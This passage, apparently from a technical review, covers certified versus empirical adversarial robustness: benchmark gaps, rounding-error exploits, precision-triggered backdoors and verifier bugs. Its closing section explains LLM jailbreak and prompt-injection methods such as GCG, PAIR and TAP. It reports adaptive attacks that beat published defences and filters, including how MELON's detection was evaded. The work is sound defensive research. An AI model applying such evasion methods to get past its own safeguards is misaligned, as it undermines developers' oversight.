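Other entries in the RobustBench table indicate roughly how much each of these matters. The training method of Addepalli and colleagues reaches 51.06% with a small network (ResNet-18) and about seven points more, 58.04%, with a larger one (WideResNet-34-10). Extra data raises another developer's large network by nearly nine points, from 57.14% to 65.87%. These effects need not add up, and they may differ for CNN7, but they show that a large part of the 31 points has ordinary causes such as network size and extra data.

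The 6.5-point drop from adversarial to certified training is about as large as the difference between two kinds of adversarial training. CNN7 scores 42.48% under attack when trained with EDAC, a newer method that improves on PGD training, and 35.93% with plain PGD training, which is slightly less than the certified network. Certified training at this budget therefore matches the robustness that plain PGD training gives the same network, but not the improvements made since.

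The attacks also differ at this step, because Mao and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the adversarially trained networks but combined PGD with the verifier's search for counterexamples on the certified ones. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses AutoAttack on both. It trains a certified CNN7 to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" with the same architecture. The student learns to give attacked images the probabilities that the teacher gives the clean ones, while an interval-bound loss keeps the student verifiable. Under AutoAttack, the teacher scores 41.99% and the student 36.69%, and the student's certified accuracy is 35.84%. With these figures, the three drops are 31.7, 5.3 and 0.9 points, so the choice of attack made little difference.

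Only the last drop compares attack and proof on one network. In the original split it amounts to 61 images.

The split depends on the order of the steps, which here means shrinking the network first and then changing the training. Reversing the order would require a certified network as large as the leaderboard's best, trained on the same 300 million images, and none of these studies trained one. Certified training could have a larger or smaller effect at that size. The split also can't show how much of the 73.71% is real robustness, because every figure below it comes from a different network.

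### Networks that resist attacks but not proofs

Sorting the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images by outcome shows how differently the two kinds of training behave at 8/255.

| Outcome for CNN7 | Certified training | Best adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without any attack | 4,572 | 2,105 |
| Broken by the attack | 1,826 | 3,647 |
| Survived the attack, no proof | 61 | about 4,248 |
| Proved robust | 3,541 | about 0 |

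Before the attack, the adversarially trained network classifies nearly 2,500 more images correctly than the certified network. Under attack, it loses three-quarters of that lead. It still classifies more images correctly, but a verifier can prove almost none of them robust. Its true robust accuracy is therefore between roughly 0% and 42.48%, while the certified network's is between 35.41% and 36.02%. The data don't establish which network is more robust.

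The "about 0" figure is uncertain for any one network because Mao and colleagues tried to verify only ten images per network. A verifier that could certify a quarter of all images would still fail on all ten images in a random sample about 6% of the time. However, the result was the same on all ten of their adversarially trained networks, so a share that large is unlikely in general.

Low certified accuracy is not evidence that a network is easy to fool. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network can be robust even if there is no way to prove it. Conversely, a linear classifier is easy to certify because a simple formula gives the distance from an input to the decision boundary, but that distance may be so small that the classifier is easy to fool.

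Several years of stronger attacks have barely lowered the scores of ordinary adversarially trained networks, so their true robust accuracy is probably much closer to their accuracy under attack than to zero. However, this is an inference from failed searches, and the close agreement between attack and proof on certified networks supports it less than it seems to. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of ReLUs that switch between active and inactive around an image, which indicates how broken up the loss surface is. On MNIST at a perturbation size of 0.1, the share was about three times lower after IBP training than after EDAC training. Certified training therefore makes a network easier to search for adversarial examples as well as easier to verify, so an attack that misses almost none on a certified network may miss more on an adversarially trained one.

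### Loose bounds

A network's certified accuracy depends heavily on the verifier. Mao and colleagues applied three levels of verification to the same CIFAR-10 networks at a perturbation radius of 2/255.

| Training method | Interval bounds | CROWN-IBP bounds | Branch and bound | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
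| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

An evaluator using only interval bounds would report a gap of 67 points for the MTL-IBP network. Branch and bound reduces the gap to three points. Every verifier handles the IBP network easily, but this network has the lowest accuracy under attack, so no verifier could have certified more than 56.10% of images.

A different verifier of the same kind would not help much. Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL, another branch-and-bound program, and found that only 15 of 10,000 images at 2/255, and nine at 8/255, were certified by one program but not the other. Loose bounds at test time now explain at most a few points of the gap for certified networks, but they remain the main obstacle for adversarially trained ones.

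### Too much constraint in training

Loose bounds also do harm during training, because the network's parameters have to keep the interval bounds narrow. This constraint has a larger effect at larger perturbation radii. In the MTL-IBP settings that worked best on CIFAR-10, the interval loss has a weight of 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255, with the remaining weight on the PGD loss.

Mao and colleagues measured how close each network's interval bounds come to the exact ones, to gauge how strongly training had constrained it. At the smaller budgets on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with looser intervals always had higher certified accuracy. At the larger budgets, the network with the highest certified accuracy did not always have the loosest intervals, and networks with similarly loose intervals could differ considerably in certified accuracy. They also found that at 8/255 none of the certified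 methods could keep more of the network's ReLUs active, which suggests that much of its capacity goes unused.

Developers can weaken the constraint only so far before certified accuracy falls. When Melis and colleagues reduced the weight of the interval loss on TinyImageNet in steps from 0.05 to 0.0005, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply.

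A different architecture does better at 8/255, which suggests that the limit near 36% comes from interval training of ReLU networks rather than from certification in general. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves limits on what standard Lipschitz networks can certify in the maximum norm and proposes SortNet, a more expressive design that works with sorted values. None of SortNet's scores can change by more than the largest change to any input value, so at a budget of 8/255, any correct prediction with a margin above 16/255 is certified without a search.

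Melis and colleagues list SortNet at 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255. Its certified accuracy is 4.6 points higher than that of their own network, so using SortNet as the best certified network reduces the 38-point difference to 33. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) leaves this budget out of a comparison of ReLU methods because Lipschitz-based networks lead there so clearly. At smaller budgets, SortNet is far behind the best ReLU networks, with certified accuracy of 56.94% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 18.18% on TinyImageNet.

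### Small networks and shared failures

CNN7 is small by current standards, partly because verification gets slower as networks grow and because the errors in interval bounds multiply with depth. Its size clearly limits accuracy under attack, but it is less clear that it limits certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues tried wider, narrower, deeper and shallower versions on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The wide version did very well, but with SABR more than half of the best trade-offs came from the standard CNN7. They gave the verifier only 300 seconds per image, which may have favoured smaller networks.

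The failures of certified networks also overlap far more than chance would explain. Mao and colleagues counted how many of six CIFAR-10 networks, each trained by a different certified method, could be certified on each image at 8/255. None of the networks could be certified on 5,206 images, compared with about 766 expected if failures were independent. All six could be certified on 2,268 images, compared with an expected 18. Either some images are intrinsically hard to certify, or methods built on interval bounds share a weakness. The data fit both explanations but rule out random variation between training runs as the main cause.

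### Under-tuned methods

Kaulen and colleagues investigated how much of the reported progress in certified training came from better methods and how much from better settings. Earlier papers usually compared a single version of each method, although every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched for each method's Pareto front, the set of versions in which neither accuracy can rise without lowering the other. They used an automatic optimiser to try 300 configurations per method and benchmark, estimating certified accuracy with bounds that take little compute, and then ran α,β-CROWN on the most promising ones.

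The table compares some of their results with the earlier benchmark. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Benchmark | Method | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
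| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.58% / 20.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

At small perturbation budgets, poor tuning had hidden much of what the methods could do. Better tuning alone gained CROWN-IBP almost nine points of clean accuracy and four of certified accuracy. At 8/255, tuning raised clean accuracy in some cases but did not change certified accuracy. Plain IBP, the oldest method, matches MTL-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier advances were smaller than claimed and that progress at larger budgets has stalled.

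Melis and colleagues report 28.19% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet as a record, but they compared their method with the older MTL-IBP figure of 27.73%. A better-tuned MTL-IBP network reaches 30.67% at nearly the same clean accuracy.

Even the tuned figures are probably too high. Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on the test images, as is usual in the field. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with settings chosen on separate images, the results were almost always worse. They also treat differences of less than half a percentage point as insignificant, because retraining with new random seeds changed results by up to that much. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) finds that this variation exceeds most published improvements, and that a seed with above-average certified robustness may lose its advantage on a second test set. The rise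 from 35.41% to 35.84% at 8/255 is therefore not clear progress. A second comparison, by Melis and colleagues, reports 35.60% for the same method.

### Whether scale will close the gap

The strongest reason to expect the gap to shrink is that certified networks have been trained on so little data. Scale and synthetic images produced much of the leaderboard's progress, while the certified networks in the CNN7 comparisons were trained only on the standard training sets. Brau and colleagues report that generated images have raised the certified accuracy of Lipschitz-bounded networks by up to eight points. They also cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about five points. Hu and colleagues found that larger networks gave higher certified accuracy at every radius only when synthetic images were added to the training data.

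Attacked accuracy may be approaching a limit. According to Brau and colleagues, the best leaderboard network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. The scaling law its developers fitted levels off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many. If attacked accuracy improves that slowly, certified accuracy has time to catch up.

The five-point rule cannot hold for long, however. Going from 50,000 images to 300 million takes about 12.5 doublings. At five points each, these would raise certified accuracy from 35% to 98%, which is more than the clean accuracy of any network at the top of the leaderboard. Most of the evidence for these gains also comes from Euclidean certificates at small radii.

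The gap at 8/255 shows little sign of closing. In 2020, the best accuracy under attack in the RobustBench table was 65.87%, and the published certified accuracy of CROWN-IBP was 33.38%, a difference of 32.5 points. The difference is now 37.9 points for ReLU networks, or 33.3 if SortNet is included. A further obstacle for developers of large models is that attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its standard form. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

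Scale will probably narrow the gap at small perturbation budgets, where better tuning and more data have both raised certified accuracy. Scaling up the same interval training looks unlikely to be enough at 8/255. A more informative test would be to train a SortNet-style network on hundreds of millions of synthetic images, because this would combine the architecture with the highest certified accuracy at that budget and the data that raised the record for accuracy under attack.

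## What a certificate does not cover

Scale and better training may raise certified accuracy, but a network with a certificate for every test image could still fail in use. A certificate guarantees only that the allowed changes to an image will not alter the prediction. Its proof also usually describes an idealised network that calculates without rounding errors.

### Stable but wrong predictions

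Cullen and colleagues describe a random version of the program that answers "frog" to everything. It produces the same label 75% of the time, whatever the input. Randomised smoothing with σ = 0.25 would give it a certified radius of 0.17 around every image, although its answers contain no information about the images.

Trained networks also make wrong predictions that are certified. In Jung and Szyller's canary audit, a network trained with CROWN-IBP learned the false labels of 164 of the 500 mislabelled training images (the canaries). About 95% of those 164 had a certified radius above zero, which guarantees that no perturbation within that radius changes the network's prediction from the false label.

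An input that an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate. The two-input network with c = 1.5 has a margin of 1.5 at the clean input (0, 0). If an attacker moves the input to (1, 0), the margin falls to −0.5 and the prediction becomes wrong. The margin changes by at most 2 per unit of Euclidean distance, so the wrong prediction has a certified radius of 0.5/2 = 0.25. If the attacker goes on to (2, 0), the margin falls to −2.5 and the wrong prediction's certified radius grows to 1.25.

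Both certificates are valid, but their radii are smaller than the attacker's changes, which were 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. This is true whenever an attack changes the predicted label, because the original input must then lie outside the certified region. An operator who knows that attackers cannot make changes larger than ε can therefore accept only inputs with a certified radius above ε. If an attacked image passes this test, the attack has not changed its predicted label. That label may still be wrong, but only if the classifier also mislabels the original.

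### Whether certificates make a model secure

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. Their argument has six premises:

1. A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class. Papers often call this the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is accurate only if the prediction is right.
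2. Researchers know the true class of each test image, but the operator of a deployed system does not.
3. Clean and attacked inputs can both have certificates, so a certificate alone does not show which kind of input has arrived.
4. Real attackers do not have to respect the norm that the certificate covers.
5. Words such as "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other safeguards.
6. Certificates can guide attackers, because a certified radius tells them where not to search.

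They conclude that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security, and that operators can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate. They also recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

The argument is right about what a bare certificate establishes. It puts less emphasis on comparing the radius with the attacker's budget, though Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate keeps the prediction constant against an attacker known to stay within the radius. The help that certificates give attackers matters mainly when they lack access to the model, since a white-box attacker can calculate the certificates anyway. The claim about users is a prediction about their behaviour, not a finding.

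Cullen and colleagues also discuss the opposing view, that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement and that researchers who write for specialists are not responsible for how others read their claims. They agree that certificates can help without providing complete security, but expect the language of guarantees to create complacency. They add that specialists also need clear limits, and that non-technical decision-makers are even more likely to overestimate what a certificate covers. Much of this disagreement would disappear if developers stated the norm, the radius and the assumptions with every certificate.

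### Rotations, patches and other norms

Many harmless-looking changes are large when measured in a norm. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel changes the values along a sharp black-and-white edge by 255 levels, far beyond a budget of 8. A sticker covering 5 by 5 pixels can change 75 values by the full range, which gives a Euclidean length of up to 8.7, compared with the largest radius of 3.0 in the smoothing results above.

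Developers can certify some of these changes separately, but a proof for rotations would not cover stickers, or the reverse. For rotations, they can add a function before the network that rotates the image, and have the verifier treat the angle as the input. A 5-by-5 sticker has 784 possible positions on a CIFAR-10 image, and each position defines its own set of allowed images. The specification format that Ladner and colleagues describe can express all of these sets together, but the verifier still has to prove all 784 cases.

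A norm ball (all the images within a given distance of the original) can also include images whose correct label is different. If an allowed change turns a horse into something else, a certificate guarantees that the classifier will get the new image wrong. This may already happen at 8/255, where Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that the original label no longer fitted about a tenth of attacked images. Cullen and colleagues argue that a large radius, such as 2, is hard to interpret without knowing whether clean images of other classes lie within it.

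Certificates also lose strength when converted from one norm to another. An attacker who changes each of n values by ε makes a change of Euclidean length ε√n. A Euclidean certificate of radius r covers all such changes only if

ε ≤ r / √n

On CIFAR-10, n is 3,072 and √n is about 55.4, so a radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness only up to 0.009 in the maximum norm, or 2.3/255. ImageNet classifiers usually receive images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, so the same radius guarantees a much smaller maximum-norm bound.

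| Certified Euclidean radius | Guaranteed maximum-norm budget, CIFAR-10 | Guaranteed maximum-norm budget, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.3/255 |
| 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 0.7/255 |
| 3.0 | 13.8/255 | 2.0/255 |

On ImageNet, a radius of 1.0 does not even cover a change of one brightness level in every value.

In the other direction, a maximum-norm certificate of 8/255 covers Euclidean changes only up to 8/255, or about 0.03, because an attacker could put the whole change into one value. Cullen and colleagues give the general rule that a certificate of radius r in the ℓp norm covers ℓq changes up to r × n^(1/q − 1/p) if q is larger than p, and up to r if q is smaller. Larger changes may be harmless, but the certificate does not rule out a successful attack. The best remedy is to certify in the norm that matches the threat, as interval methods and SortNet do for the maximum norm.

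### Images outside the test set

A certified accuracy of 35.41% on CIFAR-10 is measured on 10,000 particular images. For new images drawn at random from the same source, sampling error adds an uncertainty of about one percentage point. Certified accuracy could be much higher or lower on images from a different camera or with a different mix of subjects.

An average certified radius is also a poor guide to the radius of any one image. In Jung and Szyller's CROWN-IBP network, the average was 11.7/255 for ordinary images and 2.3/255 for canaries, and about 4.6% of the audited canaries had a radius of zero.

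To protect new inputs, a deployed system has to certify each one as it arrives. The true class is unknown, so the system can certify only the predicted one. Certified accuracy leaves out certified errors, so it is a poor guide to how far an operator can trust a certified prediction. The network with 35.41% certified accuracy correctly classified and certified 3,541 test images, and it mislabelled 4,572 others before any attack. If 500 of those errors also had certificates, 88% of its certified predictions would be right. Evaluators can measure this percentage by certifying the predicted label of every test image and counting the errors among the certified predictions.

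Live certification is most practical with Lipschitz-bounded networks, because their certificates take little computation. Some of these networks also provide what Cullen and colleagues call global robustness. The network abstains whenever its margin is too small, so if it labels two inputs within distance ε of each other, it gives them the same label. This holds for all inputs, including those outside the test set, though the shared label can still be wrong.

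As with randomised smoothing, an attacker can try to force abstentions. Suppose the system rejects every image whose certified radius is ε or less. A change of size ε can move an image up to ε closer to the decision boundary, so an image is guaranteed to pass after an attack only if its original radius is above 2ε. For an attack budget of 8/255, the image therefore has to be certified at 16/255.

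### Rounding errors in certificates

Most proofs of robustness assume exact arithmetic, but computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation. If rounding makes a calculated bound slightly too high, a verifier can certify an image that has an adversarial example.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to find such cases for MIPVerify, a complete verifier:

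1. Dim a test image until the verifier only just certifies it.
2. Use the verifier to find an allowed image whose margin is almost the lowest possible, and so almost zero.
3. Make random changes of up to 0.0000002 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, keeping those that lower the margin, until the network misclassifies the image.

The attack was tested on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images, with five ways of computing the same network on CPUs and GPUs. It succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Of those successes, 32 came with Winograd convolution, a fast method that makes larger rounding errors.

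CROWN's loose bounds gave some protection. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, which were too close to failure for its bounds to certify. CROWN was still vulnerable to an attacker who could design the network. Jia and Rinard built a network that CROWN certified and found adversarial examples for it in all five implementations.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for small changes to unaltered MNIST test images that altered a network's prediction, then tested whether a verifier would certify the network against changes of exactly that size. β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images on a tiny two-class network. A verifier based on mixed-integer programming, which combines linear constraints with yes-or-no variables, wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images on a more ordinary network. Against randomised smoothing,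 the attack succeeded up to 21.11% of the time, although the method's stated error rate was 0.1%.

These rates probably overstate the danger. For neural networks, Jin and colleagues measured the length of each change in floating point, so some changes may have been slightly longer than the certified radius. When they checked this for linear classifiers of handwritten digits, the highest success rate was 23.24% with rounded lengths but only 0.16% with a guaranteed upper bound on the length. The attacks also work only at the very edge of a certified region, so they don't threaten an image whose true radius is well above its certified one.

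Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is not a complete solution, because the error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues built a linear classifier with very large inputs for which the error in the radius reached about 1,000. They recommend rounded interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the exact value always lies between them. This reduced their attack's success rate on random linear classifiers from around 50% to zero.

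In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) showed that floating-point rounding can make randomized smoothing certificates false, and they gave a method that corrects this. In one of their examples, the standard method certifies a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example lies at a distance of 0.8. They also used the flaw to produce false certificates on CIFAR-10. The corrected method runs at essentially the same speed as the standard one on images with integer pixel values. Its certificates were very similar to the standard method's on the image classifiers they tested, so correcting for rounding need not reduce certified accuracy much.

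### Differences between the verified and deployed networks

Even a verifier that handles its own rounding correctly may analyze a different calculation from the one that runs in a product. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 after adding 1 gives 0, while subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. In double precision, both orders give 1. Graphics cards split long sums into parts, and the order of addition can vary with the hardware, the software and the number of images processed together.

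Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which covers the exact network, from practical soundness, which covers every output the deployed network might produce. To show the difference, they added backdoors to an MNIST network. Each backdoor computes a sum like the one above and switches the network to wrong labels if the result indicates a particular precision or order of addition. The table gives the accuracy of one such network in PyTorch and Flux, two machine-learning libraries.

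| Software and hardware | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, ordinary processor | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, graphics card | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, ordinary processor | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, graphics card | 0.11% | 98.11% |

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images. All ten configurations detected this backdoor, but six missed a harder version that was active in one of the eight environments. All ten missed a backdoor triggered by a change of precision. All ten also missed a third order-based backdoor, which none of the environments activated.

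These networks come from an attacker who controls the weights, so the result matters most to someone who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier. In an honestly trained network, adding the numbers in a different order normally changes the scores very little, and only images with margins close to zero are at risk.

Compression can cause much larger differences. Take a version of the two-input network with smaller weights:

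m(x) = 1.7 − 0.8 ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 0.8 ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

On the usual square, its worst margin is 1.7 − 1.6 = 0.1, so the clean input is robust. If a developer saves memory by rounding every weight to the nearest half, 1.7 becomes 1.5 and 0.8 becomes 1. The clean margin is still positive, at 1.5, but the worst margin is now 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The developer therefore has to verify the compressed network itself. Jin and colleagues cite earlier findings that verifiers designed for floating-point networks do not necessarily work for rounded ones.

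According to Szász and colleagues, interval-style bounds would be enough if the deployed system always added numbers in the same known order and the verifier followed that order with the same precision and rounding rules. They do not offer a practically sound verifier themselves. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps, so that rounding to the nearest multiple removes small errors. *TAO* (2025) notes that making calculations exactly repeatable across machines slows them down and takes engineering effort. Research on verifying the calculation as computers perform it includes *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

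### Bugs in established verifiers

Verifiers are large programs, and a mistake in the code can produce a false proof even when the method is sound. Such mistakes are hard to notice on difficult images, where no other tool can find a counterexample. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, reported proofs for every task in a vision transformer benchmark. The organisers later found these results were unsound.

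In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested verifiers on networks with known adversarial examples. They chose a random altered input near the edge of each allowed set and trained the network to misclassify it, while using adversarial training to make the network resist PGD everywhere else. They kept only the planted examples that AutoAttack and a PGD search with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps failed to find, which left 206 across 26 small networks. In two networks they examined, the average distance from a planted example to a correctly classified input was less than 0.001, which helps explain why attacks miss them.

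Any proof of robustness on these 206 tasks is false. The percentages that Zhou and colleagues report correspond to the following counts.

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on ReLUs | 10 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on ReLUs | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | Average pooling |
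| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh network and vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | None |
| PyRAT | 0 | None |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou cannot process the vision transformers, so they faced only 186 of the tasks.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both use a library called auto_LiRPA. Average pooling slides a window across the image and replaces the values inside it with their mean. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, and gave wrong bounds without warning when it did not. Agreement between the two verifiers would therefore have been weak evidence that either was right. The library's developers fixed the error after receiving the test cases. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in how it works with an outside solver, but the exact cause remains unknown.

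Kaulen and colleagues report that the α,β-CROWN team proposed a version of SoundnessBench for the 2025 competition. Tools still gave wrong answers in the main track of the 2026 competition, where Ladner and colleagues counted 955 from Agate (an early prototype), 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. Not all of these are false proofs, because the totals include cases where a tool claimed a counterexample but did not supply a valid one. Vibecheck and PyRAT had no recorded errors.

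To allow for rounding, earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount, so a proof and a counterexample for the same task could both count as correct. In 2026, the altered input had to satisfy the limits exactly. If the network's output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still earned its points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample to penalise another tool's proof.

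### Proofs that a separate program can check

Proving an entire verifier correct is usually impractical, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), but researchers have proved parts correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does this for the component of one verifier that divides up the input region. The more general solution is for the verifier to output its proof for a much simpler program to check.

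For ReLU networks, the checker can rely on the Farkas lemma. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, the lemma guarantees that some combination of them, multiplied by non-negative numbers and added together, gives an obvious contradiction. Take the two-input network with c = 3 when both ReLUs are active. An adversarial example would need

3 − 2x₁ ≤ 0

The allowed set requires x₁ ≤ 1. Doubling this gives 2x₁ ≤ 2, and adding the two inequalities gives 3 ≤ 2, which is false. The verifier has to find the multiplier 2, but the checker only has to multiply and add. A full proof contains multipliers for every case and a tree showing that the cases cover the whole square.

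Marabou can produce such proofs, but its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it has rounding problems too. Researchers therefore wrote another checker in Imandra, a language that allows exact calculation and formal proofs about programs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes this checker as the first certified proof checker for neural networks.

The proofs can be extremely large, which is a practical obstacle. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) removed facts that the verifier had derived but that were unnecessary for the final proof. This made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer.

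Few verifiers produce proofs, and most of those use their own formats. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a verifier that writes proofs in Alethe, a standard format for logic solvers, and reports that the proofs were valid in the vast majority of cases. Existing tools cannot produce proofs when a verifier first replaces the network with a simpler approximation. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a two-part proof for such cases. The first part proves the guarantee for the simpler network, and the second shows that it carries over to the original.

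Probabilistic guarantees, such as those from randomised smoothing, still lack checkable proofs of this kind, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* predicts that such proofs will need formal libraries for probability theory. A checked proof also covers only the calculation it describes, so it would not expose a backdoor that depends on the order of addition unless the proof modelled that order. The 2026 competition did not require verifiers to produce proofs, but Ladner and colleagues name this requirement as a longer-term goal.

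## Language models

The certificates described so far all start from an exact set of allowed changes, such as every image within 8/255 of the original. Nobody has defined such a set for requests to a chat model. A person who wants forbidden instructions can reword the request, translate it, present it as part of a story or spread it over several messages. Evaluators therefore rely almost entirely on attacks, and existing proofs cover little more than small edits to a text.

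### Why the image methods do not carry over

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The small steps PGD uses to change pixel values have no direct counterpart in text, because there are no intermediate values between two tokens.

A limit on the number of edits allows some changes that alter a request's meaning and excludes many that preserve it. "Do not open the valve" and "Do open the valve" differ by one word and mean opposite things, while two requests for the same instructions may share no words.

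An attack's success is also harder to establish for language models than for image classifiers. A CIFAR-10 image has a known label, but a chat model's reply has to be judged for harmfulness, usually by another language model. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, had five models judge 6,840 replies that an earlier check had flagged. One judge called 66.5% of them harmful and another called 20.0% harmful. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that the ranking of models depends on how the evaluator measures success.

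A result under attack is a strict upper bound on robustness for a deterministic image classifier, but not for a chat model, because the judge that labels the model's replies can make errors. If it mistakes harmless replies for harmful ones, the model can look less robust than it is.

### Attacks and fixed benchmarks

Researchers distinguish two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a reply that the developer has trained the model not to give. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page.

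The attack most similar to PGD is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a 2023 method that searches for a string of tokens to append to a request. It uses the gradient to choose candidate token swaps, tries many of them and keeps the best. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to optimise a 20-token suffix. That is 256,000 queries, compared with 20 gradients for a 20-step PGD attack.

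Other attacks use a second language model to rewrite the request after each refusal. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, reports that one of these, PAIR, took 34 seconds and about $0.03 on average to find a successful jailbreak. A later method, TAP, explores a tree of rewrites and drops the weak branches.

JailbreakBench contains 100 kinds of harmful request, ten in each of ten categories. HarmBench compares 18 attack methods on 33 models, and AgentDojo tests prompt injection with 97 tasks and 629 attack cases (summarised in *AUTO-ART*, Talluri 2026). These benchmarks make results easier to compare, but many developers have tested their defences only on stored attack texts that worked against older models. This is like saving the altered images that fooled one image network and testing every later network on them.

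### The October 2025 study

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For example, AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against two defences that add instructions to the prompt, and 2% against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions.

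| Type of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% for both |
| Added instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% for both |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% for all three |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
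| Hidden test | MELON | 95% |
| Hidden test | Data Sentinel | above 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

Each automated attack repeatedly proposed a text, scored the result, and kept and revised the promising attempts. In one version, the attacking model had 32 sessions of five attempts for each request, and its weights changed as it learned what worked. It also received the methods section of the paper describing the defence.

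Knowledge of the defence helped attackers against MELON, which runs a model twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If both runs take the same action, such as sending an email, MELON attributes the action to injected text. A search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this method. With full information, the search found texts that had different effects in the two runs, and success rose to 95%.

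More than 500 people also took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. On a subset where the study compared the two approaches, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human testers collectively succeeded 100% of the time. The comparison favours the humans because only one of the hundreds of competitors had to succeed for the group to be counted as successful.

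The rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because the study didn't test them all with the same benchmarks and attacks. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, which was important because automated scoring had produced errors. In one case, the attacking model earned high scores just by repeating a string many times.

### The pattern in images and in text

The results resemble those of the 2018 and 2020 studies of image defences. Training on fixed attacks failed much as FGSM training had against PGD.

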